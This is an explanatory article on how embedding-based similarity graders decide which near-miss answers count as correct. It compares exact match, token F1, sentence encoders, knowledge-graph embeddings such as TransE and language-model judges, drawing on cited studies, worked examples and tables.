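# How the choice of representation space decides which near-misses count as correct

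## What it means to grade an answer by nearness

Grading by nearness is an automatic way of deciding whether an answer is correct. A computer converts the answer being tested (the candidate) and an answer already accepted as correct (the reference) into lists of numbers, then measures how close the two lists are. If they are close enough, the candidate passes. A near-miss is a candidate that differs from the reference but is related to it, for example as a synonym, a broader term, or a rival of the same type. Any grader of this kind passes some near-misses and rejects others, and which ones pass depends heavily on how the computer converts answers into numbers.

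Developers of question-answering systems use nearness to grade free-text answers when there are too many to read. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use it to score labels, which are proposed descriptions of what some part of a network responds to, by comparing them with reference descriptions. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, closeness to a reference can serve as the reward. A monitor can also raise an alarm when a text or a model's internal state is too near a known bad example or too far from an approved one.

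### Exact match and the answers it rejects

The simpler and older test is exact match. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines a candidate answer as an exact match if and only if it belongs to the set of reference answers. In practice, a program cleans up both texts before comparing them. For SQuAD 2.0, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) describes the usual routine, which converts everything to lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The cleaned texts must then match character for character.

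This test rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. One system was asked whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806 and scored zero for answering "Napoleon" because the reference was "Napoleon's". In another case that Bulian and colleagues collected, "0.5–1.4 m" failed because the reference was "50–140 cm". In a longer example from Sekharan and colleagues, the references all describe a round trip through the sites of Milan and differ only in where the annotators began and ended the quotation. A model that describes the same trip in a different word order scores zero.

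Exact match often rejects answers that mean the same as the reference. When Bulian and colleagues asked human raters to compare non-matching candidates with their references, the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) attributed 50.3% of exact match's failures to answers with the same meaning as the reference, 20.6% to questions that ask for a list, and 15.0% to answers more or less specific than the reference. The strictness of the grader can also change which system scores higher. In tests by Sekharan and colleagues, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21 by exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.66. When another language model gave credit for equivalent meaning, Claude scored 92.81 and Gemini 91.67. This reversal comes entirely from the choice of grader, though the gap is small and rests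 on one model's judgments.

Mathematical answers are only somewhat easier to grade, even though a program can apply rules about which expressions are equal. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Their survey reports that rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a mathematical answer, but on average recognise only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general-science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58%. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, then tested four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one widely used default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop at the end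 of an expression could be enough to cause one.

Real model outputs show the same pattern. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these confirmed all but one. The checker had rejected correct answers mainly because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

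One response is to give partial credit for shared words. The usual measure, token F1, combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate with the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, giving a score between 0 and 1. But it often gives wrong answers high scores and right answers low ones. Against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", the candidate "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84, even though it is a different claim. Against the reference "women", the candidate "Queen Bees" scores 0, although the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor for women. These examples, both from Bulian and colleagues, suggest comparing the meanings of the answers instead of counting the words they share.

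### Encode, compare, apply a threshold

Nearness grading compares answers as vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. A model called an encoder maps each text to a vector, also called an embedding. The grader encodes the candidate and the reference, computes a similarity score from the two vectors, and passes the candidate if the score reaches a threshold. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) tested an early version of this, alongside methods that read both texts together. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) explains how encoding each text separately saves computation. A set of n solutions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but each solution needs encoding only once. For 1,000 solutions, that means 1,000 runs of the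 encoder and 499,500 comparisons, which take much less computation.

The comparison itself needs only a little arithmetic. For two vectors a and b:

- The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries: a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … .
- The length ‖a‖ is the square root of a·a.
- The Euclidean distance ‖a − b‖ is the length of the difference between the vectors, or the straight-line distance between the two points.
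- The cosine similarity is (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

The vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both have length 1, since 1² + 0² = 1 and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so their cosine is also 0.8. The difference a − b is (0.2, −0.6), so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 and the distance is about 0.63.

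For vectors of length one, distance and cosine carry the same information. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

and in the example 2 − 2 × 0.8 is indeed 0.4. As the cosine goes up the distance goes down, so both rank any collection of pairs in the same order. The equivalence fails when lengths vary. The vector (4, 3) points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.6), so its cosine with (1, 0) is still 0.8, but its distance from (1, 0) is about 4.24. The vector (0, 1) is much closer, at 1.41, and has a cosine of 0. Many systems therefore rescale every vector to length one before they compare anything. Cosine also needs support from the training: *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a work on grading students' answers, notes that it can measure meaning only if the encoder's training took cosine into account.

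The nearest neighbours of an item are the items with the highest similarity to it, or the smallest distance from it. Instead of applying a threshold, some graders give a candidate the label of its nearest reference. A nearest neighbour always exists, however far away it is, so this rule gives every candidate a label. One item can also be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true. If we add c = (0.6, 0.8) to the two vectors above, the nearest neighbour of a is b, with cosine 0.8, but the nearest neighbour of b is c, with cosine 0.96. In large collections some items, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others.

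A threshold determines whether a score is a pass or a fail. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, the documentation for a grader in a software library for language-model applications, gives an example with a default threshold of 0.8. Against a reference paragraph on why the sky looks blue, the candidate "The sky is typically blue" scores 0.875 and passes, while a reply that apologises for lacking the context to answer scores 0.722 and fails. Both results are right, but the reply with no content scored within 0.16 of the correct one. Other tools use thresholds for other decisions. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists a filter that drops a document as redundant at 0.95, a cache that reuses a stored answer at 0.8, and a monitor that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same and raises an alarm only when the cosine falls below 0.60.

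Cosine scores have no meaning apart from the encoder that produced them. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well, but a cosine near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one encoder and 0.189 for another. The scores differ because trained encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow part of the space, an unevenness called anisotropy, to different degrees.

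### Three kinds of space

A representation space consists of the vectors a model assigns and the measure used to compare them. Graders use three kinds, which differ in what they were trained on.

Knowledge-graph embeddings are learned from a database of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, presents TransE, a method that gives every entity and every relation one vector. The subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's. Training takes a true fact, makes a corrupted copy by swapping the subject or the object for a random entity, and adjusts the vectors until the true fact fits better than the copy by a set margin. The purpose is to fill in facts missing from the database. As a side effect, if Paris and Lyon are both "located in" France, training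 pulls both cities' vectors towards the same point, which is France's vector minus the vector for "located in".

Static word vectors are learned from running text. The Skip-gram model, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) extended, adjusts each word's vector until it predicts nearby words well. Nobody supplies definitions or facts. *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) observes that word vectors are often a side effect of such a prediction task. Each word has a single vector wherever it appears, and words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. These can be things of the same kind, such as coast and shore, or things that merely occur together, such as cup and coffee. The details of training also affect the result. For the phrase "chess master", one of the models that Mikolov and colleagues inspected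 returned "chess grandmaster" as the closest entry and another returned "Garry Kasparov", though a grader might reasonably accept only one of them.

Sentence encoders are neural networks that read a whole text and give it one vector, which can depend on word order and context as well as on the words themselves. They usually learn from pairs of texts that belong together. A common training objective moves the vectors of each pair closer together and spreads all the vectors more evenly through the space. Which texts end up near each other therefore depends on what counted as a pair. Of the encoders that Tacheny compared, one learned from paraphrases and two others from large, general collections of sentence pairs. Paraphrases share a meaning, but sentences may be paired for looser reasons, and the encoder gets no information about which reason applied.

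### Nearness and correctness

Training places items close together in a representation space when its objective rewards doing so, whether they are entities that appear in the same facts, words found in the same surroundings, or texts that somebody paired. This closeness may not match what a grader means by correct. In a LlamaIndex example, the reference is "The sky is blue" and the candidate "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918, which passes the example's cut-off of 0.6 and would also pass the default of 0.8. That score would be appropriate in a search for sentences about the colour of the sky. The library's developers explain that the score mainly captures relevance and that a high score does not imply a correct answer.

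*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence than a single example. It sorts candidate answers into ordered classes, from exact to contradictory, and reports how often a metric gives the more correct of two answers the higher score. BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual words in context by cosine, did so 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure depends on how the study ordered the classes, and the order of some neighbouring classes is debatable, such as a partial answer and a correct but wordy one. Because BERTScore compares texts word by word, the result also doesn't settle how well a single vector per text would do. Still, 56% is poor for a metric meant to look past surface wording. The physics study mentioned above treats closeness as a hypothesis to test against human marks, not as a grading method. This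 seems right, because solutions can cluster together in the space without being alike in what the examiner is assessing.

The vectors may leave out some of what makes an answer correct. Bulian and colleagues describe a question about which types of teachers are retiring the most. The reference is "secondary school teachers", and "secondary school" is an acceptable answer only because the question has already mentioned teachers. The grader in LlamaIndex encodes only the response and the reference, so passing in the question does not change the score.

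## Deciding which near-misses deserve credit

Every representation space places some wrong answers close to the reference, so anyone building a grader needs to write down which relations to the reference should pass before choosing a space. Without that list, nobody can tell whether a high score for a near-miss is a success or an error.

The table lists six candidate answers to a question that asks for the capital of Australia, where the reference answer is "Canberra". It gives a reasonable verdict on each for three purposes.

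| Candidate | Relation to the reference | Marking a geography quiz | Finding passages on the topic | Checking that the answer names a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, ACT | same answer, more detail | pass | pass | pass |
| Australian Capital Territory | containing region | fail | pass | fail |
| Sydney | same type, wrong | fail | fail | pass |
| Parliament House | associate | fail | pass | fail |
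| not Canberra | negation | fail | pass | fail |
| Canbera | misspelling | pass | pass | pass |

Only two of the six rows have the same verdict in every column, and a spelling test would also reject "Canbera". A search tool should return a passage that contains "not Canberra" because the passage is still about Canberra, but a quiz marker should reject those words as an answer. The last column would suit a developer who wants to know whether a system identified the kind of answer the question required.

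The same conflict arises in working systems. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) describes a search tool for knowledge graphs that can jump between entities with similar vectors. A jump from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois" helps when the graph has no link between them. But Gao and Metaxas warn against permanently treating "butterflies" and "female butterflies" as equivalent, because facts about egg-laying would then spread to butterflies in general. Their tool makes these jumps only during a particular search, and a language model discards the unhelpful ones.

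### Writing the rules down

Quiz organisers have long needed consistent rulings, since contestants complain about unfair ones. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, adapted the rules of two quiz competitions and one contest for question-answering systems. To see which rules mattered for machines, they studied 200 answers on which an automatic grader and human raters had disagreed. They arrived at seven:

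- Widely recognised aliases pass.
- Dates and numbers must be exact, unless the question asks for an approximation.
- An answer with less detail passes if it keeps the essential information that the question requires.
- An answer with more detail passes if the addition contradicts neither the question nor the reference.
- Sharing many words with the reference does not make an answer equivalent.
- Irrelevant or inaccurate additions make an answer incorrect.
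- A correct answer can pass even if it is missing from the list of references.

The seven rules settle most of the Canberra cases. "Canberra, ACT" passes as a more detailed answer, and "not Canberra" fails despite the shared word. Li and colleagues give a similar example for answers that name the containing region. If a question asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference is "France", then "Europe" is wrong, though it would be right if the questioner had wanted a continent. None of the rules covers misspellings, so a builder has to add one that does.

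Written rules can also distinguish between answers that receive the same score. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". Under these rules, the alias passes and the incomplete date fails.

Developers who use language models as graders often put such rules in the grading instructions, and the rules differ. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) allows answers in another language and extra text that does not conflict with the reference. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allows rounding to one decimal place and alternative names for a chemical compound. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) accepts "correct vagueness", whereas *SciEGQA* (2025) has graders reject any response that omits required information.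 A vague answer could pass under one of the last two policies and fail under the other, so their accuracy figures would not be directly comparable.

A rule may also need to take into account which answer is the reference. Bulian and colleagues count a candidate as acceptable if it is equivalent to the reference or better. Their raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" for the reference "HIV/AIDS", to which it adds relevant information. The candidate "rain", however, omits something important from the reference "infrequent rain". Cosine similarity cannot capture this difference, because cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a). With a single threshold, a grader that accepts "infrequent rain" for "rain" must also accept "rain" for "infrequent rain". When Bulian and colleagues made their trained classifier symmetric, its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.6%.

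### Similarity and relatedness

"Sydney" and "Parliament House" are both wrong answers to the quiz question, but they are close to "Canberra" in different ways. Sydney is similar to Canberra (the same kind of thing), while Parliament House is related to it (the two occur together). *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates the distinction with a car, which is similar to a bike and related to petrol. Pairs often have some of both properties, as a car and a bike do.

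Researchers commonly test word vectors against two sets of human ratings, which treat the distinction between similarity and relatedness differently. For WordSim-353, raters gave each of 353 word pairs a "similarity score" from 0 to 10. But under the instructions, 10 meant "VERY closely related", and antonyms counted as similar. The scores mostly follow relatedness. For example, coffee and cup score 6.8, and movie and theater score 7.7.

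Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They took 900 of its 999 pairs from an experiment in which people saw a word and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. The other 99 are random pairings with no recorded association. Most of the pairs are therefore related, and raters had to judge whether they were also similar. The instructions explained similarity with synonyms such as cup and mug, and contrasted these with pairs that are only related, such as car and tyre. About 50 of the 500 paid raters scored each pair on a slider from 0 to 6.

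Raters agreed moderately on both datasets. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* includes individual raters' scores, from which Hill and colleagues calculated an average rank correlation of 0.61 between pairs of raters. For SimLex-999 the average was 0.67. A rank correlation compares the order in which two people place the word pairs.

To use either set, a builder computes the cosine of each of its word pairs in a space and correlates the cosines with the human ratings. The correlation helps show whether the space follows similarity or relatedness, but it does not measure correctness. The SimLex-999 instructions give frog and toad as an example of a very similar pair, yet "toad" would be a wrong answer to a biology quiz question whose answer is "frog." By the same standard, Sydney is very similar to Canberra, so a space could match the SimLex-999 ratings perfectly and still give Sydney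 a high score when the correct answer is Canberra.

Wrong answers of the same type also vary in how close they are to the right one. *Comparing in context* (Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues, 2022) uses ratings from 365 people who compared words within a single category on a scale from 1 to 7. Among items of clothing, coat and jacket averaged 6.4, coat and gloves 3.3, and hat and overalls 1.5. A test set whose wrong answers were all as distant as hat is from overalls would make a grader look better than it is.

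### Human verdicts on whole answers

Several studies have asked people to compare a candidate answer with a reference answer. This is much closer to what a grader does than rating pairs of words without considering the question being answered.

Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, the passage that contained the answer, the reference answer and a candidate answer. Raters first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer from the reference. If it was not, they said whether it conveyed at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it did not, they answered two more questions about whether the problem was an omission or an addition. The study collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for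 chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.84. Li and colleagues, whose raters applied the seven quiz rules to a wider range of questions, report an alpha of 0.75.

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* labelled pairs of answers as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent. "Priestley" and "Joseph Priestley" are only approximately similar, because "Priestley" is less detailed. The study used 942 pairs from SQuAD, where people wrote both answers, and 3,658 from NQ-open, where a model produced one of them. It reported results separately for pairs that share words and pairs that share none.

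Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight language models answer 161 questions and labelled each of the 1,288 answers correct or incorrect, with one person per answer. They then gave the question, reference answer, candidate answer and source passage to another language model, called a judge, and asked for a verdict.

The table compares four kinds of grader with these human verdicts. The embedding column covers BERTScore in the first row and, in the other rows, an encoder that converts each answer to a vector separately. The last column covers models that read both answers together.

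| Study and measure | Exact match | Token F1 | Embedding score | Model reading both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues, accuracy | 55% | 83% | 71% | 90% |
| *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, correlation: SQuAD, no shared words | – | 0 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD, shared words | – | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| NQ-open, no shared words | – | 0 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
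| NQ-open, shared words | – | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ho and colleagues, correlation | 0.22 | 0.40 | – | 0.85 |

A model that reads both answers together did best in every row. In the first row, where each score had a threshold tuned on training data, the embedding score BERTScore was less accurate than counting shared words. The encoder that reads each answer separately was barely better than token F1 on NQ-open answers that share words with the reference. It had a clear advantage only on answers that share no words with the reference, where token F1 is always zero. On those answers, its correlation fell from 0.48 on SQuAD to 0.23 on NQ-open. The NQ-open figure is probably the better guide for a builder, because graders usually mark answers produced by a model. These encoders date from 2022 or earlier, so the results do not show how current ones would perform.

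The classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained was right 89.3% of the time when it was given only the two answers and 90.7% when it was also given the question. The gain is small because most of their cases do not depend on the question.

### Language-model judges as the standard of comparison

Language-model judges have improved since these early comparisons and are now the standard that a nearness grader has to approach. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), people graded free-text answers to questions from two difficult benchmarks. Recent language models that saw the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement when it saw the reference and 0.72 when it did not. On the two human-graded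 benchmarks, more than 80% of the errors that leading models made without a reference came from accepting wrong answers. The study kept only questions with a single correct answer and did not test answers written to fool the judge.

Later checks on judges give similar figures. In *AMA-Bench* (2026) the judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers, and in *SciEGQA* a majority vote of several judges matched them on 184 of 200. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared its judge with a rule-based checker on 70,431 answers that should be whole numbers, and the two agreed 99.31% of the time. The judge was too lenient in 351 of the disagreements and too strict in 132. The study concludes that the judge isn't systematically lenient or strict, but lenient errors were nearly three times as common.

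Judges can also give a separate verdict on each question. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares descriptions of driving scenes, dropped its embedding score because a low cosine could mean either that two answers were about different things or that they made opposite claims about the same thing. The replacement first checks whether the answers are comparable and only then whether they agree.

The main argument for grading by nearness is that it is faster and cheaper. Li and colleagues report that grading 10,000 answers took about 5 minutes with BERTScore on one graphics processor, against 140 minutes and $120 with GPT-4. Chandak and colleagues got near-perfect agreement on mathematics from a small language model judge, with only 1.7 billion parameters, so the gap has probably narrowed since 2024.

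The two methods make different kinds of errors. Li and colleagues examined the errors by hand and found that the embedding-based graders had accepted apple for pear, king for queen and left for right. Like Sydney, these are wrong answers of the same type as the correct one. GPT-4 more often erred on the level of detail, such as accepting "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question called for a specific date.

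### Error rates for each relation

An overall score can hide a complete failure on one relation. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer, rejects every wrong city, and passes every negation. The table shows its results on two test sets of 100 answers.

| Relation | Right verdict | Answers in set A | Answers in set B | Grader's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, reworded | pass | 50 | 50 | 0% |
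| Same type, wrong | fail | 40 | 25 | 0% |
| Negation | fail | 10 | 25 | 100% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 90% | 75% | |
| **Correlation with human verdicts** | | 0.82 | 0.58 | |

To get the correlation, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Set A has 50 correct passes, 40 correct rejections, 10 false acceptances and no false rejections. The correlation is then

(50 × 40 − 10 × 0) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) ≈ 0.82,

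where the four numbers under the root are the totals for answers the grader passed, answers people passed, answers people failed and answers the grader failed. Ho and colleagues describe a correlation above 0.80 as generally considered strong, yet this grader gets every negation wrong. In set B the grader behaves in exactly the same way and the correlation drops to 0.58, only because the set contains more negations. The error rates in the last column are the same for both sets.

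The judge that Ho and colleagues tested had a similar problem. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.85 overall and 0.90 on numeric answers, but only 0.35 on answers that were jobs. The exact figure for jobs is uncertain because it comes from 72 answers, eight for each of nine questions. In one case, the reference was "actor" and the judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human annotator had rejected. A written rule about extra items in a list could settle this disagreement.

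Correlations also leave out how often two graders give the same verdict. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), scores from a judge and from human experts had a correlation of 0.80 but matched exactly in only 66% of cases. Average similarity scores, like overall correlations, can hide individual errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.695 for medical answers that a language-model judge accepted and 0.284 for those it rejected. A few negations with very high scores would barely raise the average for rejected answers.

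A test set that avoids these problems takes five steps to build:

1. List the relations that matter for the purpose, with the right verdict for each. The six in the Canberra example are a reasonable start, and a sample of real answers will usually suggest more.
2. Collect about the same number of candidates for each relation. Some are easy to construct, for example by negating the reference or swapping in another city, but real model answers should be included as well. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) used both. Its judge was right on 195 of 200 constructed answers, half of them equivalent to the reference, and agreed with a human reviewer on 120 of 124 real ones.
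3. Have at least two people judge each candidate with the question in view, and calculate their agreement for each relation. If they often disagree on one relation, the rule for it probably needs rewriting. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* developed its conditions on 50 samples and tested them on another 50, which guards against rules that fit only the examples in front of their authors.
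4. Run the grader and report the share of wrong verdicts for each relation. Where a relation should pass, every error is a false rejection, and where it should fail, every error is a false acceptance.
5. Estimate the overall error rate in use by multiplying each relation's error rate by its expected share of real answers and adding up the results. If negations made up 1% of real answers, the grader in the table would be wrong 1% of the time.

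The fewer candidates a relation has, the less a perfect score on them shows about the grader's true error rate. A grader with a true error rate of 14% still has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 20 candidates. With 100 candidates, a grader with an error rate of about 3% has the same chance.

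## Knowledge-graph embeddings as the judge

A grader can use a knowledge-graph embedding in two ways. It can insert the candidate answer into the statement the question asks about, such as (Sydney, capital of, Australia), and use the embedding to score how plausible that statement is. Or it can ignore the question and compare the candidate's vector with the reference answer's. Developers train most of these embeddings for the first task, called link prediction, and often use them for the second as well.

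That second use assumes that similar entities end up with similar vectors. *INDIGENA* (2026), a method for predicting which genes are involved in a disease, makes this assumption explicitly and measures similarity with embeddings optimised for scoring facts. Portisch, Heist and Paulheim give the idea some support in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Data Mining vs. Knowledge Graph Embedding*, where they argue that predicting links and encoding entities for other uses are related tasks. But how close two entities end up depends on the training rule, and the rules differ a good deal.

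### Three training rules

Write a fact as (h, r, t), where h is the subject (or "head"), r the relation and t the object (or "tail"). TransE scores the fact by how far the head plus the relation lands from the tail:

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

A perfect fact scores 0 and worse ones score lower. DistMult, another widely used model, multiplies the matching entries of the three vectors and adds up the products:

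score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

A higher DistMult score is better. Swapping the head and the tail does not change any of the products, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia is the capital of Canberra" get the same score.

RDF2vec starts at each entity, follows links at random and records what it passes, for example "Canberra, capital of, Australia, currency, Australian dollar". It treats these walks as sentences and trains word vectors on them, usually with Skip-gram or a similar method, and without any rule for scoring facts. Entities that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

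The way walks are generated affects which entities end up close together in the embedding, and therefore which near-misses score well, even when the facts in the graph stay the same. Portisch and Paulheim, in *The RDF2vec Family of Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, compare walks that list only entities, which favour relatedness, with walks that keep one entity and list the relations around it, which favour similarity. Walks of the second type would record "capital of" next to both Canberra and Oslo, even if the two cities had no neighbours in common in the graph. *GeoRDF2Vec Learning Location-Aware Entity Representations in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) makes walks more likely to step between places that are geographically close.

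### What TransE credits

TransE pulls the vectors for Canberra and Sydney towards the same point if the graph locates both cities in Australia. If it fits both facts perfectly, the two vectors are identical, because each equals Australia minus "located in". Their cosine is then 1, so any threshold that accepts one city also accepts the other. If each city's vector plus "located in" only lands within a distance ε of Australia, the two cities' vectors are at most 2ε apart.

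Scoring the whole fact does not help either. If TransE also perfectly fits the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the vector for "capital of" must equal Australia minus Canberra, which is also the vector for "located in". Since Sydney has the same vector as Canberra, the false statement (Sydney, capital of, Australia) gets a perfect score of 0.

Real embeddings don't fit every fact perfectly, because training stops adjusting the embeddings for a fact once it beats its corrupted copy by the required margin, and each city has other facts that pull it elsewhere. Training also seldom teaches the model directly that Sydney is not the capital, because corrupted copies are made by substituting a random entity. In *Sem@K*, Hubert, Brun and colleagues (2023) trained TransE with one corrupted copy per fact for at most 400 passes through the data. One of their graphs has 37,335 entities,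 so the chance that a particular wrong city ever replaced the right one in a given fact was at most about 400/37,335, or 1%. Most random replacements are not cities at all, so the model mainly learns to reject answers of the wrong type.

TransE's fit also makes the distance from Canberra to Australia equal to the length of the "located in" vector, and the distance from Canberra to Sydney close to zero. TransE therefore tends to place another entity of the same type nearer to the reference than the region containing the reference.

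TransE can fit some relations perfectly only by giving different entities the same vector. It represents a fact as h + r = t, so if Parliament House is in Canberra, Canberra is in Australia and Parliament House is also in Australia, all three facts fit perfectly only if the vector for "located in" is zero. The three places then share one vector. A relation that holds in both directions, such as "twinned with", has the same effect, because h + r = t and t + r = h together require r = 0. In *Towards Semantically Enriched Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Alam, van Harmelen and Acosta list both kinds of relation among those that TransE cannot represent.

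Other models don't force entities with a shared fact to coincide. TransH, an extension of TransE, first projects the entities onto a surface specific to the relation, so two cities need to match only after projection. In DistMult, the score for a fixed relation and tail is the dot product of the head vector with (r₁t₁, r₂t₂, …). If that second vector is (1, 0), the heads (2, 5) and (2, −5) both score 2, although their cosine similarity is −0.72. A grader that compares DistMult vectors by cosine may therefore give a candidate little credit for sharing a fact with the reference.

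### Right type, wrong answer

Hubert and colleagues measured how often link-prediction models choose an entity of the right type. Their metric, Sem@K, is the share of the K highest-scoring answers to each incomplete fact that have a type suited to the relation. For example, the subject of "director" should be a film. The table shows how often the top answer had a suitable type and how often it was the answer held back for testing, using YAGO3-37K, a graph drawn from the general-purpose knowledge graph YAGO.

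| Model | Top answer correct | Top answer of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 8.0% | 98.9% |
| TransH | 9.1% | 99.5% |
| R-GCN | 4.6% | 99.3% |
| CompGCN | 26.9% | 99.8% |
| ConvE | 35.0% | 93.3% |

As the Canberra derivation predicts, at least 90.9% of TransE's top answers were of the right type but were not the expected answer. A grader using such a model could do very well if it only had to check whether an answer names a city, but a quiz marker using it would accept many wrong cities.

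The figures for correct answers are low partly because Hubert and colleagues deliberately kept difficult relations and did not tune the models for the best possible ranking. Knowledge graphs also omit true facts, so some answers counted as wrong may be right. Even so, ConvE was correct more than four times as often as TransE, yet it chose answers of the wrong type more often. A builder therefore has to measure correctness and type accuracy separately.

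### Neighbours in the space and in the graph

The second way of grading depends on whether entities with similar vectors are also similar in the graph. *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with seven link-prediction models and RDF2vec on six graphs. For each entity, it compared two ranked lists of nearest neighbours, one by cosine similarity in the embedding and the other by shared facts in the graph.

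The paper measures shared facts with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of facts two entities share divided by the number of distinct facts they have between them. In its example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar, but they live in different cities and have different friends. They share one fact out of five, so the coefficient is 0.2. A two-hop version follows two links and ignores the entity in the middle. Bob and Julie both live in a city in Germany, both live in a city in Baden-Württemberg, and both have a friend who works for Vodafone. They share three paths out of six, so the two-hop coefficient is 0.5.

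The measure of agreement between the lists is rank-biased overlap. At each depth d, it takes the first d entries of both lists and computes the share that appears in both. The final score is the average of these shares over all depths up to k:

RBO = (1/k) × Σ |S₁:d ∩ T₁:d| / d, for d = 1 to k

Here S₁:d and T₁:d are the first d entries of the two lists. Suppose the embedding's list for Canberra is Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, and the graph's is Melbourne, Sydney, Wellington. The shares are 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and 2/3 at depth three, so the overlap is about 0.56. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Agreement near the top counts for more because those entries are included at more depths.

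The next table gives the average overlap for the ten nearest neighbours, using one-hop facts. It covers four of the seven link-prediction models.

| Graph | TransE | DistMult | TuckER | ConvE | RDF2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.033 |
| YAGO4-19K | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.461 | 0.368 | 0.154 |
| Codex-S | 0.266 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.495 | 0.043 |
| Codex-M | 0.101 | 0.212 | 0.239 | 0.343 | 0.019 |
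| AIFB | 0.456 | 0.463 | 0.712 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| DBpedia50 | 0.123 | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.053 |

On FB15K-237, a common test graph drawn from Freebase, TuckER scores 0.364. If the two lists agreed equally well at every depth, they would share between three and four of their ten entries. TuckER scores 0.712 on AIFB, a small graph with 16 relations, and 0.166 on DBpedia50. A result from one graph therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave on another.

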